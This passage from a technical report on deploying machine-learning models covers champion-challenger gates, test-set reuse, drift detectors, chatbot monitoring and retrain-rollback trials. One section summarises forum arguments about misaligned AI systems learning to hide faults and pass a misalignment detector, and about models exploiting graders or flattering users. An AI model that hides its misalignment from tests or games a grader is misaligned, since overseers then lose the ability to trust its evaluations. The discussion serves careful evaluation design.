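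A champion-challenger gate has to measure the difference between two models, which is harder than measuring one model's accuracy. The simple method needs 641,684 labels for one-point precision. Renggli and colleagues reduce this to about 67,000 when the models disagree on no more than 10% of cases. The reduction works for the same reason that pairing helped in the previous section. Only the disagreements need labels, so each new challenger requires at most about 6,700. The paper gives 2,188, but the formula for that figure has no term for repeated use. Renggli and colleagues also replayed eight successive entries to a 2019 competition on recognising emotions in text, with 5,509 test cases. The simple method would have needed 44,268 labels to measure differences to within two points. With the reductions, the 5,509 cases were enough for that precision when the gate's results were hidden, and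 gave a precision of 2.2 points when they were reported.

The system counts how often the team has used the test set. When the count reaches the agreed limit, the system alerts the team that it needs a new set, and the team can give the old one to the developers to use in their work. Renggli and colleagues found that many of their users could manage 30,000 to 60,000 labels for every 32 models, which two to four engineers could produce in a day at two seconds a label. Nobody can label a payment as fraud that quickly. To measure the share of frauds its model catches with five-point precision, the invented processor needs 6,279 known frauds, which take about a week of traffic to collect. One-point precision takes 157 days of traffic, plus the label delay, and by then the oldest cases are a season out of date.

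The gate can also hide its results by accepting every model and emailing the real result to an address that the developers can't read. The label requirement then falls to the "results hidden" column. The held-out set becomes an audit set, but the gate no longer blocks releases. Somebody has to act on the email, and if they block a release, the developers find out that the model failed. *ease.ml/ci* describes a compromise in which the gate reports every failure but requires a new test set as soon as a model passes. Until then, the only possible history is a run of failures, so the gate needs no more labels than if it had hidden the results. This suits a gate that few models pass, since one that passes most challengers would use up a test set almost every time.

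### Making a test set last longer

The reusable holdout method uses the training data to answer most questions about a model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues call their main version Thresholdout in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). When a developer asks for a model's accuracy, the software compares its accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the held-out set. If the gap is below a threshold with random noise added, the developer gets the training figure and learns only that the two are close. If the gap is larger, the developer gets the held-out figure with noise added. After giving out a fixed number of these held-out figures, the software stops answering questions. The noise limits how much any single held-out case affects the answers, and therefore how much a developer can learn about that case.

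Dwork and colleagues showed the danger by simulating an analyst with 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases. Each case had 10,000 random inputs and a coin-toss label. The analyst picked inputs that seemed to predict the label in both sets and built a model from the best 500. The model's estimated accuracy on the ordinary held-out set was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the estimates stayed within the four-point threshold of the true accuracy. In another simulation, with 20 slightly useful inputs, the analyst using Thresholdout still found a good model.

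Those simulations used less noise than the proof requires. With 32 questions, five-point precision and a budget of one large gap, the paper's theorem requires more than eight million held-out cases. Thresholdout is meant for an analyst who asks a huge number of questions and rarely overfits. It also suits a release pipeline poorly, because the held-out payments come from a later period than the training payments. A change in fraud between the two periods creates a gap unrelated to overfitting, and that gap uses up the budget.

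The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competition scoreboards, reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of one point, the best score can improve at most about 100 times, so nearly all the answers are repeats that reveal very little. On a 4,000-case test, going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the theoretical limit on the Ladder's error by about 13%. Under ordinary scoring, the error that the majority-vote attack can cause grows with the square root of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a contest on the competition website Kaggle, and the rankings barely changed. There had been little overfitting in that contest, so the result shows only that the Ladder does no harm in normal use. The evidence that it protects against overfitting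 comes from the simulated attack.

A gate that promotes a challenger only if it beats the champion by a clear margin works much like a Ladder, provided it reports nothing else. A non-inferiority gate does not, because accuracy can fall and rise again and the number of passes is unlimited. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also shows that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If 50 automated agents each have their own best score to beat, and they pool what they learn, the gate needs 50 times as much data. They should therefore all compete against one champion.

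Error-budget recycling keeps the pass/fail answer but divides the permitted risk more sensibly than the basic correction, which gives every possible history an equal share. With 15 updates, the basic correction has to cover 32,767 tests, most of which will never take place. Feng and colleagues' method lets the developer assign larger shares to the likely histories, and an approved model's share passes to the tests that follow it. Two refinements account for the similarity between successive models. One requires the developer to write an updating plan in advance, and becomes more powerful the more closely the actual updates follow that plan.

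In the simulation with the developer who overfits, all the corrected methods kept the chance of approving an inferior model to the intended 10%. In another simulation, with 800 test cases and 15 updates that were mostly real improvements, the equal-share correction approved two updates on average, recycling alone approved 4.5, and recycling with a written plan approved 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 with equal shares. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records with 500 test admissions, though the differences were smaller. This approach is the most practical of the three for a hospital or a small lender because it works with hundreds of cases.

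### Why old benchmarks still work, and whether automated search would spoil them

The theory above covers the worst case, and experience with public benchmarks has been much better. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes two 2019 studies whose results surprised its authors. Recht and colleagues took models built for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had reused for years, and tested them on completely new images. The models ranked in nearly the same order as before. Roelofs and colleagues found that a team's rank on Kaggle's public scoreboard, which it could check repeatedly, predicted its rank on data kept back until the end very well. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that this second study covered a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the test set.

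If every model loses ten points on new data, their order stays the same even though the original scores were too high. A stable order is good enough for a gate that compares a challenger with a champion, but not for one that requires 95% accuracy before a system can go into service.

Blum and Hardt suggest one explanation for the mild results. Researchers who use the test only to see whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect running the Ladder by hand. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another explanation. A thousand models that make mostly the same mistakes give far fewer chances for a lucky score than a thousand unrelated ones. Renggli and colleagues note that five well-known ImageNet models, built over several years, differed in correctness on at most 25% of the images. Kaggle competitors also know that the final ranking uses data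 they can't test against, so overfitting the public scoreboard hurts them.

An automated search changes some of these conditions. The number of attempts alone is not the main problem, because the largest lead that luck produces grows slowly with the number of challengers, as long as the search ignores the scores when it generates new ones. The previous section's test had 10,000 cases and disagreement on 4.1% of them. If 500 challengers were all exactly as good as the champion and their errors were unrelated, the luckiest would appear to lead by about 0.6 points on that test. With 10,000 challengers, the lead would be about 0.8 points.

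A search that learns from the scores can combine many small chance gains, as the majority-vote attack does. Under the *ease.ml/ci* formula, a loop that receives 10,000 pass/fail answers needs about 1.4 million labels for five-point precision. If the loop doesn't receive those results, 3,684 labels are enough. An optimiser that receives exact scores and aims only to raise them isn't running a Ladder, and it faces no final ranking. Similarity between models may still help, since automated searches often make small changes to one model. But Feng and colleagues' simulated developer also made small changes, and it fooled the uncorrected gate three times out of four.

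*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines ordinary automated tuning, in which software tries many model settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. About 40% of runs showed some overtuning, meaning that pursuing the validation score too far worsened results on outside test data. The paper also cites theory that reuse does less damage when there are many possible answers, so it should do less on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, than in fraud detection, which has two. The benchmark record therefore supports reuse by a team that submits a few dozen challengers and looks at little more than whether each one wins. It is weak evidence for the safety of a loop that reads exact scores thousands of times a night, and the experiments with automated optimisers later in this report are better evidence on that.

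### New cases, a different measure and no feedback

The methods so far protect against overfitting to particular cases, but not against a mistake in how the company decides which answers are right.

Suppose a held-out set contains 1,000 frauds. Cardholders disputed 800 of them and overlooked 200 small ones, so the processor's labels mark only the 800 as fraud. The champion catches 720 of the disputed frauds and 160 of the overlooked ones. The challenger, trained on the same kind of labels, treats small suspicious charges as genuine, so it catches 740 disputed frauds and none of the overlooked ones. The gate measures a rise in the share of frauds caught from 90% to 92.5%, but the true share falls from 88% to 74%. The gate also counts the champion's 160 catches of overlooked frauds as false alarms.

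A new month of payments labelled in the same way would give the same wrong result, and a larger sample would only make the processor more confident in it. New data would reveal a challenger that had memorised last month's cases, but to detect one that benefits from a flaw in the labels, the processor needs a different measure, such as the telephone survey of cardholders. The same problem arises if a language model marks a chatbot's answers and prefers long ones, or if users reward flattery, as in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025.

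| What is independent | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The cases | Memorised answers and lucky scores on the old cases | A model that exploits the grader, if the grader stays the same |
| The measure | Exploitation of the old grader | Memorised correct answers, if the cases stay the same |
| The results, which never reach the training loop | Nothing by itself, but it stops developers from tuning to the test | Any fault the model learned elsewhere, including from the same grader in training |

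An audit set provides the last kind of independence, but its results can still mislead if the processor labels transactions by whether they were disputed. The challenger learned to ignore small frauds from its training labels, so this can happen even if nobody tunes against the audit set. A telephone survey is a different measure, but the model will gradually overfit to it too if the team adjusts the model to the survey results every month.

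It can be hard to tell whether two measures are really different. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a post on the AI research website Alignment Forum, points out that training on something very similar to a test weakens the test, even if the developers never use the test itself. For example, two graders built on language models from the same company might both give long answers higher scores. A team can check for this overlap by training a spare model to satisfy one grader and seeing whether the others still detect its faults.

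### Choosing with a test and training on it

That post replied to *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the same site, which argues that using a test to choose among finished models is much safer than training a model to pass it. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In the post's example, 10% of the developers' training ideas produce an aligned system, and a test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. A small change to any misaligned system that fails the test will let it pass.

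If the developers save the test for the end, throw away each system that fails and train another from a new idea, they will eventually get one that passes. The odds that it is aligned are the original odds multiplied by how much more often aligned systems pass:

(10 : 90) × (90 : 10) = 1 : 1

A system that passes a test kept out of training therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned. If developers instead reward passing during training, the easiest fix for a misaligned system that fails is a small change that hides the problem. Every system then passes, and the chance that one is aligned stays at about 10%. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker. Someone who can translate a phrase on the spot probably speaks French, but if the phrase is on a poster round the corner, people can look up the translation first.

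The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is, by the post's own account, a judgement about how training would go. The reply argues that training on a test can also make more systems aligned. If it raised the share from 10% to 60% and made the test worthless, the developers would have a 60% chance of an aligned system, compared with 50% from selection. Rejecting finished models is also expensive. In the example 18% of systems pass, so the developers would train between five and six on average, at a hypothetical cost in the reply of $10 billion each. The advantage of selection also depends on a good test and a reasonable starting share. If only 1% of systems are aligned and they pass twice as often as the others, selection raises the chance to about 2%.

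Testing more candidates doesn't by itself weaken the argument. If each attempt is independent and the developers take the first system that passes, the chance is 50% whether that system was the second attempt or the two-hundredth. But an automated pipeline rarely meets both conditions.

A champion-challenger process will usually keep the best candidate, not the first acceptable one. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits the grader and scores 99, while the rest never score above 95 and a tenth of them score above 90. A team that takes the first candidate above 90 has about a 1% chance of picking one that exploits the grader, however long it searches. For a team that takes the highest scorer, the chance is about 1% with ten candidates, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 10,000.

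The pipeline may also build new candidates from the ones that passed. According to the original post, real validation works partly like this, but overfitting to validation data is a much smaller problem in practice than overfitting in training. Suppose, in the same example, that each new candidate is a slightly changed copy of one that scored above 90 and inherits any exploit. Exploiters always pass and honest candidates pass one time in ten, so each round multiplies the odds of exploitation by ten. The share of exploiters rises from 0.1% to 1%, then 9%, then 50% after three rounds. By then the team is training on the test, even if no model had the test in its training data.

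Attempts are rarely independent either. According to the reply, different training runs may be almost identical, and the same people tend to come up with all the ideas, so each failure is evidence that the rest are bad too. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work or that none do. The average is still 10%, and a system that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If ten systems fail before one passes, the chance is only 19%, and after twenty failures it is about 3%. To judge a model that has passed, a company therefore needs a record of how many candidates failed before it, including any that the automated search discarded.

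## What drift detectors can and cannot detect

An alarm from a drift detector is one reason to build a new challenger. Detectors differ mainly in whether they monitor the model's inputs, its outputs (such as the share of payments it blocks), or its errors once labels arrive.

### The population stability index

Banks most often check inputs with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides a feature into bins and finds the share of cases in each bin during the reference period (*q*) and now (*p*). The index adds up one term for each bin:

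PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*)

Suppose 50% of payments used to be small, 30% medium and 20% large, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. The small payments contribute (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.022, the medium ones contribute nothing, and the large ones contribute 0.1 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.041. The PSI is about 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 needs no action, so the processor would get no alert even though the share of large payments has risen by half.

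*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the customary levels for the population stability index to a 1994 book on credit scoring by Edward Lewis. In his example, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher one may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis did not derive these levels from a statistical test, and not everyone uses them. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper level at 0.2. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) notes that people use these benchmarks without considering how often they cause false alarms or miss real changes.

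When nothing has changed, the PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, multiplied by (1/*m* + 1/*n*), where *B* is the number of bins and *m* and *n* are the sample sizes. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk*, confirmed this in 10,000 simulations and recommend at least 400 cases in each sample. With three bins, chance alone pushes the PSI above 5.99 × (1/*m* + 1/*n*) only 5% of the time. That limit is 0.12 with 100 payments in each period, so a PSI of 0.063 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 payments in each, the limit is 0.012 and the same PSI is strong evidence of a change. The customary threshold of 0.1 matches this 5% limit only with about 120 cases per period for three bins, or 340 for ten.

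Potgieter and colleagues simulated how often the index reaches 0.25, the level at which a new model may be needed. These are their results for ten bins.

| Cases in the new sample | No change | True index of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | Under 0.01% | 4.3% |
| 500 | Under 0.01% | 0.03% |

They treat both columns as evidence against the fixed levels. The false alarms in small samples are a clear fault, but the low figures in the last column are easier to defend, because a true index of 0.1 is well below 0.25 and a large sample should show that.

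In large samples, an ordinary significance test can flag changes too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of 100,000 bank customers whose share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although few bankers would care about the change. The population stability index (PSI) is only 0.0001. Potgieter and colleagues instead test whether any category has moved by more than a tolerance that the bank chooses, such as five percentage points. This is the same idea as a non-inferiority margin.

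Even a well-calibrated index doesn't show what changed. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks the whole population's credit for a marketing campaign. This adds an enquiry to everyone's file, so a scorecard that counts recent enquiries rates people as riskier although their actual risk hasn't changed. Monitoring only the model's average output can miss a change, because one attribute may raise scores while another lowers them.

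### Testing hundreds of features every day

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples without grouping values into bins. For each payment amount, software calculates the share of reference payments and the share of today's payments at or below that amount, then finds the largest gap between the two shares across all amounts. With 1,000 payments in each sample, chance produces a gap of more than six percentage points about 5% of the time. Other two-sample tests examine all the features together. In adversarial validation, for example, software trains a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and raises an alarm if the classifier does clearly better than guessing.

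If the processor tests 300 features every day at the 5% level and nothing ever changes, it can expect 15 false alarms a day. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the chance of any false alarm to about 5% a day, so the processor would still have false alarms on about 18 days a year. To keep the chance below 5% for the whole year, it would have to test each feature at a level of about one in 2.2 million.

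The processor can use such a strict level because it handles a million payments a day. The strict level raises the change needed for an alarm from about two standard errors to five, which is still only about a third of a percentage point for a feature that splits payments evenly. But real changes of that size happen all the time, for instance between a Friday and a Saturday, and no correction for chance removes those alarms. For a small lender with 200 applications a day, a strict test will miss large changes.

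*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with 14 features and no drift. With an alert level of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 cases, on 12 days with 150 cases, and on fewer than two with 200. With 300 or more cases, it raised almost none. The KS test averaged fewer than 0.5 days with false alarms at every sample size. When Singh added up to 20 years to people's ages, the KS test detected the largest shifts on up to 90% of days.

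Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the results tables show the same counts with and without it. Uncorrected tests of 14 independent features would raise an alarm on about half of all days, so the software probably corrected both sets of results. The PSI figures don't depend on this correction.

### When the inputs stay the same

Suppose one-dollar charges make up 2% of payments and one in 1,000 of them is fraudulent. Thieves then start using these charges to test stolen cards, while honest customers make fewer of them. The charges still make up 2% of payments and look the same in every recorded feature, but one in ten is now fraudulent.

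A detector that uses only inputs will raise an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed, so if its false-alarm rate is 5%, its chance of detecting the new fraud is also 5%. Monitoring the champion's scores doesn't help, because the champion calculates them from the same inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. Unless some assumption links the old data to the new, collecting more unlabelled inputs gives a more precise estimate of how the inputs are distributed but no information about the correct answers.

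Label-free detectors rely on the inputs and the correct answers changing together, according to *Time to Retrain?* (2024). Real fraud usually changes the inputs a little, but the change can be too small to notice. If thieves added 100 one-dollar charges to a daily total of 20,000, the increase would be smaller than the ordinary random variation in that total, which has a standard deviation of about 140.

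### Estimating accuracy without labels

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that the same limit applies to estimates of accuracy. Old labelled data and new unlabelled inputs are enough to calculate any model's accuracy on the new data only if further assumptions leave one possible relation between the new inputs and their labels. Covariate shift is one such assumption, provided the old data included the same kinds of input. Another is label shift, in which the share of each class changes but cases within a class look the same as before.

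A hypothetical clinic uses a model that diagnoses flu in everyone with a fever. Of 1,000 past patients, 200 had flu, and 160 of those had a fever. Another 80 patients had a fever without flu, so the model was right 88% of the time. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 24% to 45%.

| Assumption | What stays the same | Estimated share with flu | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Two-thirds of patients with a fever have flu | 33% | 82% |
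| Label shift | 80% of flu patients have a fever, and 10% of others | 50% | 85% |

The temperature records fit both rows equally well, so the clinic has to use what it knows about the season to choose between them. Both rows may be wrong, since a disease can become more common while mutations or vaccines also change its symptoms, as *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) points out.

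Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence, uses the model's confidence in each answer. If the model gets 10% of old labelled cases wrong, the software finds the confidence level that 10% of all those cases fall below. If 18% of new cases fall below that level, it estimates that accuracy has fallen to 82%. Across a range of image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. The method works when the model becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate. In the one-dollar example, the champion's confidence would not change, so the estimate would stay the same while the champion missed more fraud.

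### Detectors that use errors

Once labels arrive, the processor can monitor the champion's mistakes directly. Overall accuracy is useless when fraud is rare, so the processor should give these detectors only the known frauds, with a 1 for each fraud the champion missed and a 0 for each it caught.

The drift detection method (DDM) calculates the error rate *p* over all the cases so far and its standard error *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It stores the values from the point where *p* + *s* was lowest. It gives a warning when *p* + *s* exceeds the stored *p* by two of the stored standard errors, and reports drift at three. After 1,000 cases with 5% errors, DDM reports drift when *p* + *s* reaches about 7.1%. If the error rate on new cases then doubles to 10%, DDM needs about 400 more cases to report it. After 10,000 cases at 5% it needs nearly 1,000, because *p* averages the new errors with many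 more earlier cases.

The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running sum, adding for each case the error (0 or 1) minus the average error so far and a small allowance. It raises an alarm when the sum rises a set threshold above its lowest point. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10% and the allowance is half a percentage point, the sum grows by about 0.045 per case at first, so reaching a threshold of 50 takes at least 1,100 cases. A lower threshold detects the change sooner but causes more false alarms.

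ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results and tries dividing it into an older and a newer part. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than chance can plausibly explain, ADWIN reports drift and discards the older part. The window grows while performance is stable and shrinks after a change, which avoids DDM's problem with long histories.

A delay of 1,000 frauds adds only about a day to the processor's wait for disputes, but a hospital that sees ten relevant patients a day would wait more than three months for 1,000 cases.

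### Alarms only for harmful changes

With enough data, all three methods can report a rise in errors too small to matter. Podkopaev and Ramdas propose a test that raises an alarm only if the model's risk, its average loss on the company's chosen measure, has risen by more than a set tolerance. A change in the inputs that leaves the model about as accurate as before should not trigger an alarm.

Suppose the champion got 10% of 10,000 held-out cases wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, the company can be 97.5% confident that the champion's true error rate was below 11.4%. Adding a tolerance of five percentage points gives an alarm level of 16.4%. As each new label arrives, software updates a lower limit for the current error rate, using a confidence sequence like those in the section on comparing models, and raises an alarm when that limit exceeds 16.4%. If the true error rate has risen by five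 points or less, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. Larger increases in the error rate trigger the alarm sooner. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in loss grows.

When performance may drift gradually, the test applies to the average risk since monitoring began, so it can be very slow to detect a decline after a long good period. If the error rate was 10% for 300 days and then jumped to 30%, the average would take another 141 days to pass 16.4%. To remedy this, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The company then gives up the 5% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm, and must judge the detector by the average time between false alarms.

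The method works with labels that arrive late or in batches, and it assumes nothing about which kind of drift has occurred. But the labelled cases must represent the cases the company cares about. For blocked payments, the processor would need the weighted random sample described earlier.

### How detectors compare

Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. Before testing a detector on one dataset, they tuned it on the other six. The table gives average ranks for sudden changes, from 1 (best) to 14, on a score that combines missed changes and false alarms.

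| Detector | Data it uses | Input columns reordered | High values of one input removed | One class relabelled as another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | Errors | 2.7 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| ADWIN | Errors | 7.6 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| DDM | Errors | 11.4 | 7.3 | 9.9 |
| Page-Hinkley | Errors | 12.9 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| STUDD | How well a second model imitates the first | 6.8 | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| ABCD(X) | Inputs | 1.0 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

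ABCD(X) was the best detector of reordered inputs and among the worst when only the labels changed, as the theory predicts. It also did badly when high values of one input disappeared, so a detector that monitors inputs can still miss a change in them. SEED, which compares recent errors with older ones, and a similar method called STEPD were the most consistent. Most detectors did worse on gradual changes. The experiment was easier than real monitoring because every label arrived immediately and shuffling removed the weekly and seasonal patterns that can cause false alarms.

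Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten detectors at their default settings on 16 datasets. ADWIN found the most changes and was among the fastest, but raised more false alarms. DDM and Page-Hinkley raised fewer false alarms but were slower. The paper also tested detectors on the errors that three models made on one artificial stream of gradual changes. The delays below cover only the changes each detector found.

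| Model making the errors | Detector | Cases between false alarms | Average delay, in cases | Changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, a simple probability model | ADWIN | 9,728 | 518 | 40% |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 238,456 | 2,689 | 70% |
| Decision tree that grows with new data | ADWIN | 6,846 | 603 | 20% |
| Decision tree that grows with new data | DDM | 1,408 | 711 | 40% |
| Tree that also replaces outdated branches | ADWIN | 4,365 | 405 | 30% |
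| Tree that also replaces outdated branches | DDM | 23,130 | 358 | 80% |

On the same data, DDM went about 170 times as long between false alarms with one model as with another. This may help explain why *What Changed?* (2026) reports much worse results for it. That comparison tried to adjust each detector until it raised no false alarms on unchanging data, but DDM raised them at every setting. Page-Hinkley stopped only at a threshold so high that it missed every change in SEA, a standard artificial stream, and ADWIN missed 60% of those changes. The adjusted error detectors also raised alarms when only the inputs had changed, which could trigger unnecessary retraining in an automated pipeline.

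A company therefore can't rely on a published ranking to choose a detector. It can get more relevant figures by replaying its past data through its own model, with labels arriving as late as they really did, and adding known changes to see which ones the detector finds. An alarm's usefulness also depends on what the pipeline does next, and the next section describes trials of this.

### Monitoring a language-model application

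The comparisons above mostly use tables of numbers and categories, and none tests a chatbot. For text inputs, a team can convert each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings, and run a two-sample test on the embeddings. It can also sort questions into topics and calculate the PSI of the topic shares. Iovine and colleagues mention embeddings as the usual approach for images and video but did not test them, so their false-alarm rates may not apply to text.

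Drift detectors that monitor embeddings have the same limit as those that monitor other inputs: they can't detect a change in the correct answer if the inputs stay the same. Suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, and nobody updates its chatbot. Customers ask the same questions and get the same answers, which are now wrong. The embeddings, the length of the answers and the share of questions the chatbot refuses to answer all stay the same.

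A supplier may also change the underlying model without the shop's knowledge. The shop can check for this by sending the chatbot the same set of questions every day. If the answers shift by more than their usual random variation, that points to a change in the model, its instructions or the documents it uses, rather than in what customers ask. The shop still needs someone to decide whether the new answers are worse.

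Staff can label a random sample of real conversations, and the shop can apply a harmful-shift test to the labels. Using a second language model as a grader is cheaper, but a grader that relies on the old refund policy will mark wrong answers as correct. Prediction-powered inference uses the staff's labels to correct the grader's estimate of the error rate. Suppose the grader marks 4% of 100,000 answers as wrong. In a random sample of 500 of them, it marks 5% as wrong and staff mark 11%. The grader's figure is six percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 10%. This estimate is more precise than one from the 500 labels alone if the grader usually agrees with staff, but a grader that often disagrees adds little, and the shop would have to pay for more human checks. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution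 Shifts* (2026) applies this approach to continuous monitoring, with a limit on false alarms.

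## Simulated trials of retraining, alerting and rollback

After a drift alarm, a pipeline can train a challenger, or alert a person and keep the champion. If a challenger is already receiving some live traffic, the pipeline can also withdraw that challenger. Sadeghian and colleagues turned these choices into a set of rules called RAR (Retrain-Alert-Rollback) and tested it against six simpler policies on recorded data.

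RAR retrains only when there is a drift alarm, enough labels and a loss of accuracy, which in these trials had to be at least five points. If there is an alarm but one of the other conditions fails, RAR alerts a person. It also alerts a person, even without a drift alarm, when accuracy falls by a smaller amount or the inputs look slightly wrong.

### Three reasons to roll back

Each new challenger goes through two canary stages. In the first, it decides one case in five until 300 of its cases have labels. In the second, it decides every case until another 600 have labels, while the old champion scores the same cases in the background. RAR can roll back at either stage, and the cause of the rollback determines how long it must wait before retraining.

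| Cause of rollback | Test | Wait before retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than the champion | Accuracy more than three points below the champion's on the canary cases | 1,500 cases, or less in an emergency |
| Corrupted data | Several checks in a row find missing, frozen or wildly unusual inputs | 5,000 cases, or until 200 in a row are clean |
| Worse than a trivial baseline | Less accurate than always giving the commonest answer | 1,500 cases, or less in an emergency |

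The baseline test is needed because drift can make both models inaccurate. A challenger with 40% accuracy will pass a comparison against a champion with 35%, even though always giving the most common answer might be right 60% of the time. The corruption test uses only inputs, so it can respond before any labels arrive. If labels stop arriving, the canary times out and RAR rolls back.

The long wait after corruption prevents RAR from training another model on the same bad data. An emergency means that accuracy has fallen by about 15 points, enough labels have arrived and the inputs are clean.

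A challenger that avoids rollback must still beat the champion by a small margin. RAR counts the second-stage cases that only one model got right, and the challenger's lead on them must be at least the square root of their number. This is McNemar's test at a lenient significance level, which an equally good challenger passes about 16% of the time. With 60 such cases, the challenger must get at least 34 right. A challenger that is truly one percentage point better, and differs from the champion on 10% of cases, will fail more often than not, in which case RAR keeps the champion.

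Heavy disagreement with the champion is a poor trigger for rejecting a challenger, in a canary as well as in a shadow test. Suppose a sudden change reverses the right answer to a yes-or-no question. A champion that was right 90% of the time is now right 10% of the time, so a good challenger that is right 90% of the time disagrees with it on at least 80% of cases. A broken challenger that guesses at random would disagree on about half. A limit on disagreement would therefore reject the good challenger before the broken one.

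RAR instead checks for a challenger that gives the same answer to every case while the champion's answers vary, and it also requires the two models to disagree on many cases. That combination would not work for fraud, because a challenger that approved every payment would disagree with the invented processor's champion on only about 0.2% of them. The processor would do better to monitor the share of payments blocked.

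### One update takes 6,390 cases

RAR can respond to a change only as fast as labels arrive. Sadeghian and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases between the start of a change and the promotion of a new model:

*L* ≈ max(*L*_D, τ + θ*W*) + (τ + *W*₁/*p*) + (τ + *W*₂)

Here *L*_D is the time the detector takes, τ is the label delay, *W* is the training window and θ is the share of it that needs labels. The canary stages need *W*₁ and *W*₂ labelled cases, and *p* is the challenger's share of traffic in the first stage. At the default settings, the formula gives:

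- **Training:** 800 + 0.7 × 2,700 = 2,690 cases
- **First canary stage:** 800 + 300/0.2 = 2,300 cases
- **Second canary stage:** 800 + 600 = 1,400 cases

The total is 6,390, and slow detection adds to it only if the detector needs more than 2,690 cases. The study's original plan, which left out the label delays in the two canary stages, predicted 4,790.

RAR falls behind when the correct answers change again before it can retrain. In one test stream, they reversed every 2,253 cases, but RAR cannot train a model until 2,690 cases after a reversal, by which time the next reversal has happened. Its estimate of the champion's accuracy before the change was also wrong by 31 points, because its comparison period overlapped earlier reversals. In 25 of 30 runs on this stream, RAR did worse than a model that was never retrained.

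Seven of the streams had changes spaced clearly enough to test the formula. RAR beat a policy that retrains at every alarm on two of the three streams that left time for a full cycle. On the four that did not, it lost three times and roughly tied once. These results fit the formula, but seven streams are too few to confirm it, and one of the two wins became a loss when Sadeghian and colleagues used a different type of model.

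The formula gives a discouragingly long cycle for fraud detection. If the hypothetical processor waits a month for labels, the last 30 days of any training window are unlabelled. Those 30 days can make up at most 30% of the window, so the window must be at least 100 days long. Two more months of label delay in the canary stages bring the cycle to over 160 days. Investigators' reports arrive sooner, but they cover only payments that already looked suspicious.

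### No policy won everywhere

Eight of the 13 data streams are public records on electricity prices, forest cover, weather, flights, poker hands and insects (three streams). Sadeghian and colleagues created the other five by inserting drift or corruption into some of the same records. Labels arrived 800 cases late, and every policy trained the same kind of decision tree.

The six baselines were never retraining, retraining every 2,700 cases, retraining at every alarm, retraining at every alarm with a canary, only sending alerts, and retraining at an alarm if the expected gain exceeded the cost. Policies with a canary ran 30 times on each stream, but the runs differed only in which cases went to the challenger, so they show the effect of chance in that assignment and are not 30 independent trials.

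The score for each run, called net utility, is:

correct predictions − ρ × (retrainings + 0.05 × alerts + 0.2 × rollbacks)

Here ρ is the number of wrong predictions treated as equal to one retraining. When ρ was 1, scheduled or alarm-triggered retraining had or tied for the best average score on each of the 13 streams. RAR beat alarm-triggered retraining on three of them.

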